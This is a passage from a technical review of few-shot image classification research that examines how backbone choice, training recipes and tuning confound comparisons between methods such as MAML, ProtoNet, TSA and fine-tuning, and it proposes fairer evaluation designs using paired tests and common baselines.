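Luo and colleagues tuned the rules more evenly than the training methods. They searched for good settings for each rule on validation data, but trained all their re-implemented networks for 60 epochs with the same initial learning rate and took the other networks from published checkpoints. Their MetaOptNet scores 2.1 points below its published 5-shot result, so some of the spread between training methods probably comes from the training recipe.

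Controlling for the backbone also improved the standing of fine-tuning, which had looked poor on Meta-Dataset. Luo and colleagues found that the original comparison had given each method its own backbone. The papers that introduced TSA and a similar method then used stronger backbones for their own methods but copied the old fine-tuning scores. With the same backbone, fine-tuning beats both methods in nearly every case. However, it needs a much lower learning rate for the backbone than for the new classifier, and one episode can take minutes or hours.

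### Stable rankings, unequal gains

These findings seem to conflict with the interactions in smaller studies, such as the 8.6-point interaction between Baseline and RelationNet in the 2019 grid, partly because Luo and colleagues tested rankings rather than the size of gains. Replacing nearest class mean with fine-tuning on Meta-Dataset adds 4.9 points to a ResNet-50 trained with DINO and 10.5 to a ResNet-12 trained with ProtoNet. That is an interaction of 5.6 points, but it doesn't change the ranking, because fine-tuning scores higher with both models.

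Each of the 25 networks also combines an architecture, a training method and a dataset. The test therefore cannot tell whether the training method interacts with the architecture, which is what the 2019 grid had examined. Three training methods appear on both Conv-4 and ResNet-12, and their scores with nearest class mean allow a small check:

| 5-shot gain from Conv-4 to ResNet-12 (points) | mini-ImageNet | Meta-Dataset |
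|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| ProtoNet | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| MAML | 11.2 | 4.6 |

On mini-ImageNet, the larger backbone helps all three methods about equally. On Meta-Dataset, it helps ProtoNet almost three times as much as it helps MAML, and ProtoNet moves from 3.6 points behind MAML to 4.1 points ahead. RelationNet is not in the grid, so its interaction with Baseline has not been checked.

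The amount of training data also changes the comparison. Luo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on subsets of ImageNet using ProtoNet and ordinary training, with both methods processing equal numbers of images. The two performed about equally on small subsets, but ordinary training did better as the data grew. The runs also separated the effects of the number of classes and the number of images, which earlier experiments had mixed. Adding images per class soon stopped helping, while test error kept falling as a power law in the number of classes.

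A better ImageNet classifier is not always a better few-shot backbone. Luo and colleagues compared supervised networks using nearest class mean without fine-tuning. ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network, classifies 83.7% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 68.6% for ResNet-18. But on the nine other datasets, its few-shot accuracy averages 76.6%, compared with 79.3% for ResNet-18.

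### Test classes far from the training classes

The choice of adaptation rule matters most on Meta-Dataset, where the test images are often unlike those in the training set. Arnold and Sha (2021), in *Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning*, looked for the same effect within single datasets by controlling how far the novel classes were from the base classes.

They first train a network on all the classes of a dataset and average its feature vectors for each class. They then fit two centres among these averages, one for training classes and one for test classes. The distances to the centres define two probability distributions over the classes, *p*_train and *p*_test, and the program minimises

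$$J = -\sum_i \log \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{\text{train}}(i) + p_{\text{test}}(i)\big) + \lambda\,\big(D(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) - R\big)^2$$

The first term clusters the classes around the centres. The second pushes the divergence *D* between the two distributions towards a target *R*, which is 0.04 for an easy split and 0.96 for a hard one. The 60% of classes that best fit the training side become base classes, and the rest go alternately to test and validation.

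The table gives 5-shot results on the hardest splits. EMNIST contains handwritten characters and LFW10 contains faces. The two ImageNet columns use ResNet-12, and the others use Conv-4.

| Method (accuracy, %) | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet | tiered-ImageNet | EMNIST | LFW10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 50.46 | 60.36 | 78.64 | 89.81 | 85.48 |
| Ordinary training, nearest class mean | 53.02 | 61.86 | 81.90 | 90.96 | 82.26 |
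| The same, with fine-tuning | 70.98 | 70.47 | 83.57 | 93.51 | 83.35 |
| MAML | 55.73 | 62.25 | – | 91.92 | 86.36 |

Fine-tuning raises accuracy on all five datasets, by 1.1 to 18.0 points. On faces, it still scores 2.1 points below ProtoNet, although Arnold and Sha write that MAML and fine-tuning "dominate on all datasets". The 18-point gain on CIFAR-100 is surprisingly large for five gradient steps on 25 images. It is more than twice the gain Luo and colleagues report from fine-tuning an ordinarily trained ResNet-12 on Meta-Dataset.

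Showing that adaptation matters more as the distance grows would require fine-tuning scores on the easy splits, which Arnold and Sha do not report. They do report easy-split scores for MAML. As the divergence rose, MAML lost accuracy more slowly than the three methods without feature adaptation on all four datasets where they could run it. On mini-ImageNet the difference was small, with MAML losing 6.7 points per unit of divergence and the others losing 7.2 to 7.4.

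Random splits do not fit the trend. On CIFAR-100, MAML beats ordinary training by 3.9 points on a random split, compared with 2.7 on the hard split and 1.2 on the easy one. The hard splits also group similar classes together in the test set, which is a second source of difficulty.

Arnold and Sha's comparison is otherwise careful, with one architecture per dataset and every method tuned separately on every split. But they used no augmentation, and ordinary training reached only 71.88% on the standard mini-ImageNet split, almost 8 points below the simple baseline of Tian and colleagues. Fine-tuning may improve features trained this way more than it would improve stronger ones.

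Luo and colleagues provide better evidence for the main claim, because they used augmentation and tested the same ordinarily trained ResNet-12 on images similar to its training data and on images very different from it. In five-shot tests, fine-tuning beat nearest class mean by 0.9 points on mini-ImageNet and 7.9 on Meta-Dataset.

A similar pattern appears in sound classification. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) tested 11 classifiers on the same frozen features from CLAP, a model trained on audio and text. Their 5-shot scores differed by at most 2.6 points when each class kept its usual background noise, but by up to 14.5 points when the backgrounds changed.

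### MAML on a deep backbone

MAML scored poorly on the residual networks of the 2019 grid, and Ye and Chao traced part of the problem to how researchers usually train it. They ran it on Conv-4 and the wider ResNet-12 with 1 to 20 gradient steps per episode and a range of learning rates. On one-shot tasks with ResNet-12, increasing the number of steps from 5 to 15 raised the best accuracy from 62.90% to 64.42% on mini-ImageNet and from 59.08% to 65.72% on tiered-ImageNet.

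MAML also gained a lot from the larger backbone. Its best Conv-4 scores were 54.89% and 50.89%, and ResNet-12 added 9.5 and 14.8 points. Its 64.42% with ResNet-12 is almost 10 points above the best MAML score in the 2019 grid, partly because of the extra steps and partly because Ye and Chao started from a backbone already trained in the ordinary way on the base classes.

MAML needs many steps because it learns starting weights for five output slots, but each episode assigns its classes to those slots at random. Accuracy before the first step is therefore about 20%, even on the training classes. The assignment also affects final accuracy. Of the 120 possible assignments for an episode, the best scored about 15 points higher than the worst, on average.

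Ye and Chao's solution is to learn a single weight vector *w* and copy it to every slot. All *N* classes then start with equal probability, and one gradient step with learning rate α changes the weights of class *k* to

$$w_k = w + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,(m_k - \bar m)$$

where *m*ₖ is the mean feature vector of the class's support images and *m̄* is the mean over all classes. A single step is enough to produce a classifier based on class means, much like ProtoNet's. With five different starting vectors, the later steps also have to overcome the differences between them.

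*MAML is a Noisy Contrastive Learner in Classification* (2021) supports this explanation. In its experiments, 1-shot training converged equally fast with any number of steps when the starting classifier was set to zero. The need for many steps may therefore come mostly from the classifier rather than from the depth of the backbone.

Deeper networks do not always help MAML. *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) reports that MAML's accuracy on mini-ImageNet fell as standard residual networks from the PyTorch library grew to 152 layers. Those networks differ from the ones designed for few-shot benchmarks, so the architecture could matter as much as the depth.

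### Adding episodes after ordinary training

Yinbo Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of episodic training more directly with their two-stage method, Meta-Baseline. They tested the same backbone before and after the episodic stage, both times classifying images by cosine similarity to the class means, so any gain comes from the episodic training.

| Benchmark and backbone | 1-shot: before / after (%) | 5-shot: before / after (%) |
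|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet, ResNet-12 | 58.91 / 63.17 | 77.76 / 79.26 |
| tiered-ImageNet, ResNet-12 | 68.07 / 68.62 | 83.74 / 83.74 |
| ImageNet-800, ResNet-18 | 83.51 / 86.39 | 94.82 / 94.82 |
| ImageNet-800, ResNet-50 | 86.07 / 89.70 | 96.14 / 96.14 |

ImageNet-800 is a random division of ImageNet into 800 base and 200 novel classes. At one shot, ResNet-18 with the extra stage of episodic training slightly outperforms ResNet-50 without it. Episodic training adds 3.6 points to ResNet-50 and 2.9 to ResNet-18, so the bigger backbone does not make it redundant here. At five shots, episodic training helps only on mini-ImageNet.

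The gain from episodic training seems to depend on the first stage. When Luo and colleagues repeated the mini-ImageNet comparison from a stronger starting point of 62.88% at one shot, episodic training added 2.0 points at one shot and nothing at five.

Training on episodes can also reduce accuracy on novel classes. Yinbo Chen and colleagues found that this accuracy could fall even as accuracy on new images of the base classes kept rising. When they skipped ordinary training and used only episodes, accuracy was higher on the base classes but much lower on the novel ones.

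### MAML and ordinary training on the same network

*Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* (Miranda, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compares MAML with training a network in the ordinary way, freezing its features and fitting a new final layer. Both methods used the same architecture and optimiser and trained until they converged. This makes the comparison fairer than most, although the optimiser may suit one method better than the other. The "ResNet-12" in these runs has only 1.4 million parameters, less than a fifth of the usual number.

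Averaged over datasets, the differences are tiny. Miranda and colleagues divide each difference in accuracy by the standard deviation across episodes, a measure called Cohen's *d*. The averages are 0.09 in favour of ordinary training on datasets with similar tasks and 0.105 in favour of MAML on datasets with diverse tasks. Statisticians usually call anything below 0.2 small. But the first average conceals large differences in both directions, as these results for MAML with ten steps show:

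| Dataset | Task diversity | Ordinary training (%) | MAML (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 0.106 | 75.3 | 80.9 |
| FC-100 | 0.107 | 43.2 | 48.9 |
| Aircraft | 0.110 | 57.6 | 66.7 |
| mini-ImageNet | 0.119 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| Birds | 0.120 | 78.5 | 85.7 |
| tiered-ImageNet | 0.124 | 79.1 | 69.5 |
| Delaunay (abstract art) | 0.128 | 73.4 | 66.5 |
| Textures | 0.129 | 60.0 | 51.9 |
| Flowers | 0.138 | 92.1 | 89.9 |

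Task diversity is the average distance between tasks, where distance depends on which weights of a reference network matter for each task. Miranda and colleagues conclude that high diversity favours MAML. This table shows the reverse, with MAML scoring higher on the five least diverse datasets and lower on the other four, so diversity as they measure it is a doubtful explanation for which method does better. The scores still differ by 5 to 10 points on most of these datasets, and network size cannot explain the differences because both scores in each pair come from the same architecture.

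They also varied the width of a five-layer network from 2 to 512 filters, using a mixture of mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS, handwritten characters and abstract art. Going from 2 filters to 256 raised accuracy by about 23 points with both ordinary training and MAML. At all seven widths tested in that range, the two methods stayed within 3 points of each other, and the gap showed no steady trend. At 512 filters, ordinary training dropped to 65.3% while MAML reached 72.4%.

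## How to compare methods so that the backbone does not decide the result

One few-shot method can score higher than another by chance or because of a confound such as a stronger backbone. Testing on more episodes reduces the noise from sampling them at random, but it does not remove the confound.

### A clear gap that came from the backbone

On mini-ImageNet at one shot, Dhillon and colleagues report 65.73% ± 0.68 for transductive fine-tuning on WRN-28-10, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The 95% interval implies a standard deviation between single episodes of

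$$\frac{0.68 \times \sqrt{1000}}{1.96} \approx 11 \text{ points}$$

They compare this with MetaOptNet's 62.64% ± 0.61 on ResNet-12. The gap is 3.1 points, with a combined margin of √(0.68² + 0.61²), or ±0.9, so the random choice of episodes almost certainly did not cause it.

The difference in backbones could have produced the original gap. On ResNet-12, the same baseline scores 62.35% ± 0.66, which is 0.3 points below MetaOptNet. Testing the original pair on 10,000 episodes would have narrowed the baseline's interval to about ±0.2 and made a misleading comparison look more reliable. The ResNet-12 comparison is still not fully controlled, because MetaOptNet uses a wider version of the network and the baseline uses the query images as a group.

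Dhillon and colleagues also suggest that progress "may be illusory" because accuracy varies so much between episodes. That variation is weak evidence, and confounding is a better reason for doubt. Some episodes are much harder than others, but the mean accuracy over 1,000 episodes can still be precise.

### Reused images and single training runs

The usual interval also leaves out some sources of random variation. A 5-way 1-shot episode with 15 query images per class uses 80 images, and mini-ImageNet has 12,000 test images, so a test of 1,000 episodes uses each image six or seven times on average. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oops, I Sampled it Again* that the resulting interval, which they call a closed interval, only describes the variation from drawing new episodes from the same images.

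An open interval also allows for the choice of images, which requires that no image appears in two episodes. With *C* classes of *N* images each, *K* ways, *S* shots and *Q* query images per class, the number of possible episodes is then about

$$T \approx \frac{CN}{K(Q+S)}$$

For mini-ImageNet at one shot, that is 150. If the standard deviation stays at 11 points, the interval widens from ±0.7 to ±1.8.

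Lafargue and colleagues calculated both kinds of interval on nine of Meta-Dataset's image collections. The examples below use logistic regression on CLIP features at five shots, with 600 episodes for the closed intervals.

| Collection | Test images | Closed interval | Open interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | ±0.52 | ±4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | ±0.85 | ±5.59 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | ±0.88 | ±1.89 |
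| Quick Draw | 7,710,295 | ±0.66 | ±0.36 |

On small collections, the open interval can be about nine times as wide as the closed one. On Quick Draw, the open interval is narrower than the closed one because the dataset has enough images for far more than 600 separate episodes.

Open intervals are still weak evidence of how the methods would compare on other classes. Lafargue and colleagues treat the classes in each episode as newly sampled too, but each of mini-ImageNet's 20 novel classes would appear in about 37 of the 150 episodes.

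Neither interval includes the variation between training runs, which Wei-Yu Chen and colleagues put at 1 to 2 points on mini-ImageNet in the notes to their code. If retraining moves a score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the margin on the 3.1-point gap above grows from ±0.9 to ±2.9. Averaging five runs of each method would reduce it to ±1.5.

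Recent work on other tasks suggests that variation between training runs can be larger than the sampling error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language model fine-tuning, changing only the random seed moved scores about twice as much as expected from the usual error bar for a 1,000-question test. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) retrained a few-shot vision-language system with three seeds on each of eight datasets and reports a standard deviation that averaged 28% of the mean score. Neither figure applies to mini-ImageNet, but both are good reasons to train more than once.

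### Testing both methods on the same episodes

An episode that is hard for one method is usually hard for others too. If both methods face the same episodes, one can subtract their accuracies episode by episode, and much of the shared difficulty cancels out. For accuracies *A* and *B*, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

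Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two systems on traffic signs. If each method has a standard deviation of 11 points, pairing at that correlation reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 15.6 points to 8.9. Over 1,000 episodes, the margin shrinks from ±0.96 to ±0.55 points. Without pairing, the same precision would take about three times as many episodes.

One study compared three classifiers on CLIP and DINO features, which gave 135 comparisons across nine datasets. Closed confidence intervals, the usual practice, showed a significant difference in 114 of them, compared with 57 for open intervals and 94 for paired tests. Of those 114 comparisons, the paired tests left 12 undecided and favored the other method in one.

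The reversal involved traffic signs, where fine-tuning DINO had seemed to beat a nearest-class-mean rule on CLIP features. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that a method can win on one dataset but lose on the wider distribution it was drawn from. A change in the mix of classes seems at least as likely an explanation. When images could not repeat, the accuracies they list for traffic signs fell by 6 to 9 points, far more than can be explained by either interval. The mix had probably changed, because classes with many images can fill more episodes before they run out.

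They also recommend using fewer query images per class, about one for one-shot tasks and five for five-shot tasks, so that more episodes can be run. This works well for methods that classify each image separately, but it changes the task for a transductive method, which then has fewer unlabelled images to learn from.

Pairing makes any difference between two systems easier to detect, including one that comes from the backbone. A statistically clear difference can also have little effect on a single task. With a mean gap of 3.1 points and a paired standard deviation of 8.9, the worse method would score higher in roughly a third of the episodes if the differences followed a normal distribution.

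### Measuring how hard an episode is

Dhillon and colleagues proposed a measure of hardness that would put episodes with different numbers of classes and labelled images on one scale. It uses a fixed reference network φ, for which they chose a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. They build their usual initial classifier from the support set using this network's outputs, and record the probability *p*(*y*|*x*) that it gives to the correct class of each query image. The hardness of the episode is

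$$\Omega_\varphi = \frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q} \log\frac{1-p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

where *Q* is the query set and *N*_q its size. An image with *p* = 0.5 contributes 0, and one with *p* = 0.2 contributes log 4, or 1.39. Higher values mean harder episodes. The value does not depend on the methods under test, so different teams could use the same scale.

Dhillon and colleagues tested transductive fine-tuning and its initial classifier on episodes of 5 to 160 classes, plotted accuracy against hardness, and fitted a straight line for each method. On mini-ImageNet, the area under the line was 208 for transductive fine-tuning and 194 for the initial classifier. On ImageNet-21k, it was 475 for transductive fine-tuning and 484 for the initial classifier. They recommend choosing a method's settings by this area instead of tuning them separately for each number of ways and shots. Doing so would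 remove one common source of unequal tuning.

The hardness scale depends heavily on the number of classes. The classifier's scores are cosines, and if they lie between 0 and 1, as they do in the baseline, the hardness of an *N*-way episode must be within 1 of log(*N* − 1). Every 5-way episode then falls between 0.4 and 2.4, and every 160-way episode between 4.1 and 6.1. A line fitted across all episodes therefore mostly shows accuracy falling as classes are added. Dhillon and colleagues note that episodes with the same way and shot lie on a different line.

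The measure does not control for the backbone of the system being tested. If WRN-28-10 gives better features than Conv-4, its accuracy will be higher at the same hardness, and the method will have a larger area under the line because of its backbone. The measure also does not control for the training recipe, extra training classes or use of the query images. The reference network has also trained on mini-ImageNet's novel classes, so episodes that are easy for it may not be easy for a system that has never seen those classes.

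Dhillon and colleagues left validating the measure to future work. The measure could help compare results from papers that used different episodes. If both methods can run on the same episodes, comparing them episode by episode is simpler and needs no reference network.

### One classifier on several backbones

Some methods work only on one type of backbone. TSA needs a convolutional network, and eTT, a similar method, needs a vision transformer. Xu, Frank and Holmes (2025), in *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification*, say that the two cannot be compared directly on a shared backbone. Their classifier, the MIV-head, runs on both types and leaves the backbone frozen.

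The MIV-head is named after multi-instance verification, the task of checking whether a "bag" of examples contains a match for a query. It treats each class's support images as a bag, some of which may represent the class poorly. For each query image, it weights the support images and combines them into a class prototype, so the prototype changes with each query. It also uses features from several layers of the backbone and learns which parts of an image to weight most. The head trains only on the episode's support set.

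Xu and colleagues tested each method on the same 600 episodes from each of 17 datasets and compared accuracies with paired t-tests. All the backbones had been pre-trained on ImageNet, with or without labels. The table gives average accuracies.

| Backbone | Nearest class mean (%) | TSA or eTT (%) | MIV-head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 63.5 | TSA: 73.1 | 75.3 |
| ResNet-50, without labels | 64.3 | TSA: 73.8 | 74.6 |
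| ViT-small, with labels | 65.7 | eTT: 74.1 | 74.9 |
| ViT-small, without labels | 70.1 | eTT: 78.0 | 76.4 |

The MIV-head leads in three of the four rows. In the last row, eTT leads by 1.6 points when both methods use the same patch size. The MIV-head reaches 77.8% with a version of the transformer that cuts images into smaller patches, but eTT ran out of memory on that version. Xu and colleagues describe the 77.8% as generally on par with eTT's 78.0%, although the two results use different backbones.

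The shared episodes made small differences detectable. With the ResNet-50 trained without labels, the MIV-head scored 96.7% ± 0.4 on flower photographs and TSA scored 96.3% ± 0.4. The intervals overlap, but the difference was significant at the 1% level in the paired test.

Although the methods shared a backbone, the MIV-head trained on extra, altered copies of the support images, while TSA and eTT ran with their default settings. With the ResNet-50 trained with labels, the MIV-head led TSA by 3.7 points on nine of the datasets, and by 1.7 points without the extra copies. Xu and colleagues say that adding the copies to the other methods could have exhausted memory or taken too long. Being able to use them is a practical advantage of the MIV-head, but it is separate from having a better classification rule.

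The ranking also depends on which ResNet-18 the methods use. With ordinary ImageNet weights, the MIV-head beats TSA by 1.2 points on average. With a version that other researchers trained specifically for few-shot tasks, it loses by 2.1 points. The two networks also differ somewhat in architecture. Knowing only that the backbone is a "ResNet-18" is therefore not enough to predict which method wins.

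TSA and eTT can be compared through a reference method only if that method suits both backbones equally well. At least one of the MIV-head and nearest class mean does not, because they rank TSA and eTT in opposite orders. On the backbones trained with labels, TSA scores 2.2 points below the MIV-head and eTT scores 0.8 below it, which favors eTT. TSA scores 9.6 points above nearest class mean and eTT scores 8.4 above it, which favors TSA.

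### A design that separates method from backbone

A fair comparison tests every method and a simple baseline on every backbone. It reports each method's gain over the baseline separately for each backbone, and any change in that gain between backbones. A single average is not enough when the order of the methods reverses, as the worked examples from the 2019 grid show. Within a backbone, all methods should start from the same trained weights where possible. Methods that train the backbone themselves should get the same images, augmentation and image size.

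Choosing each method's settings needs as much care as choosing the backbone. Lafargue and colleagues chose their methods and models based on the 2023 grid of 25 networks, in which fine-tuning ranked first on Meta-Dataset. But in their tests, fine-tuning was significantly better than a classifier that needs less compute on the same features in only 4 of 36 cases, and significantly worse in 14. They warn that this result depends on their settings. Different settings are a likely reason for the disagreement, since the 2023 team had searched for good ones.

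Equal effort could mean the same number of trial settings or the same computing time for each method. Neither is perfectly fair, because a method with one setting to tune needs less searching than a method with six. The best practical choice is probably to give each method the same fixed budget for tuning its own settings, and to select those settings on validation classes, never on the test episodes.

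Searching for settings also uses labelled images that a real few-shot user may not have. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) recommends counting validation examples as part of the labelled data and reporting every setting tried. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2023) warns that few-shot learning lacks reliable ways to choose settings or methods.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, found that the best learning rate for the backbone varied by a factor of 25 across ten one-shot tasks drawn from the same satellite-image dataset. They therefore run each method with a range of settings and combine the predictions. On the satellite images, nine individual settings scored between 42.5% and 71.0%, and the combined predictions scored 70.7%. On aircraft, the individual settings scored between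 60.5% and 61.9%, and the combined predictions scored 63.3%.

This approach needs no validation labels and tends to penalise methods that work only with specific settings. However, someone still has to choose the range, and a range that suits one method may be too narrow for another.

Papers should also disclose whatever they could not equalise: the exact network and its weights, the training recipe, image size, pre-training data, extra training classes, and whether the method uses the query images as a group. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* does some of this well. At one shot, its largest network scores 6.4 points below the ProtoNet that Lee and colleagues trained on ResNet-12. The paper says the comparison is "not strictly controlled" and lists differences in architecture, regularisation, training and episodes. Readers therefore know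 not to attribute the whole gap to architecture, though measuring architecture's share would require new runs.

### Cost, old networks and specialised designs

The full design takes 450 training runs per dataset for six methods and three backbones, with 20 trial settings and five final runs for each combination. Few teams would have enough compute to do this with large networks, and some methods are also slow to test.

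A smaller version keeps most of the benefit. Testing a new method, its strongest rival and a simple baseline on two backbones takes six combinations, or 150 runs with the same tuning, which is enough to check whether the new method still leads when the backbone changes. Using frozen pre-trained networks reduces the computation much further, because a team can compute the features once and reuse them for every classifier. This reduction doesn't apply to methods that change the backbone in each episode.

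Hu and colleagues call the standard backbones "somewhat out-of-date". Researchers kept using Conv-4 and ResNet-12 partly because the benchmarks have too few training images for larger networks. A careful ranking of methods on Conv-4 may be of little use to someone who would never deploy that network.

There is a good case for adding a modern backbone, but small ones are still worth keeping. Training a ResNet-12 only on the base classes guarantees that the novel classes are new to the system, which is hard to establish for CLIP. Small networks are also useful on devices with little memory. Testing each method on one small backbone trained from scratch and one modern pre-trained backbone would cover both settings.

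Methods made for one architecture are harder to compare. Adapting TSA to a transformer would test a different method from the one its designers proposed. It is reasonable to leave that combination out, explain why, and compare TSA with other methods that run on the same convolutional network. That comparison supports a claim about TSA on that type of network, but the two published scores are not enough to show that TSA beats eTT as a method.

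### Free choice of backbone, measured against a baseline

Hu and colleagues propose a different rule, in which pre-training data and architecture are "freely chosen and clearly reported". Researchers would then measure how much a few-shot method improves on a linear classifier, on fine-tuning, or on Hu and colleagues' own pipeline, using the same data and architecture. A stronger backbone would not count as progress in the method, because the baseline would use it too. This approach requires much less computation than a full grid, works for methods tied to one architecture, and allows new networks to be used in the benchmark as they appear.

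The rule works only if the baseline is strong. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, tuning the learning rate raised fine-tuning's average accuracy on Meta-Dataset from 76.1% to 83.1%. A new method that scored 80% would beat the untuned baseline by 3.9 points but trail the tuned one by 3.1. Researchers should therefore report the gain over the best permitted baseline, tuned as carefully as the new method.

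Gains measured on different backbones are also hard to compare. ProtoNet's 1.0-point gain on the pre-trained ViT-small started from a baseline of 97.0%, so no method could have gained more than 3.0 points. A weaker backbone leaves room for much larger gains. Dividing each gain by the baseline's error rate helps with this ceiling, and shows that ProtoNet's gain removed a third of the remaining errors. It does not remove the interaction between method and backbone, which is why TSA and eTT changed places when the reference method changed.

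Researchers who choose their own backbone can also report only the one on which their method looks best. Requiring every paper to include one common backbone would limit this and still let researchers add others. Luo and colleagues offer some evidence that this requirement would matter. In paired tests over 6,000 tasks, they found that sophisticated methods often had a negligible practical advantage over fine-tuning the whole network, while the choice of pre-trained model had the largest effect on accuracy.
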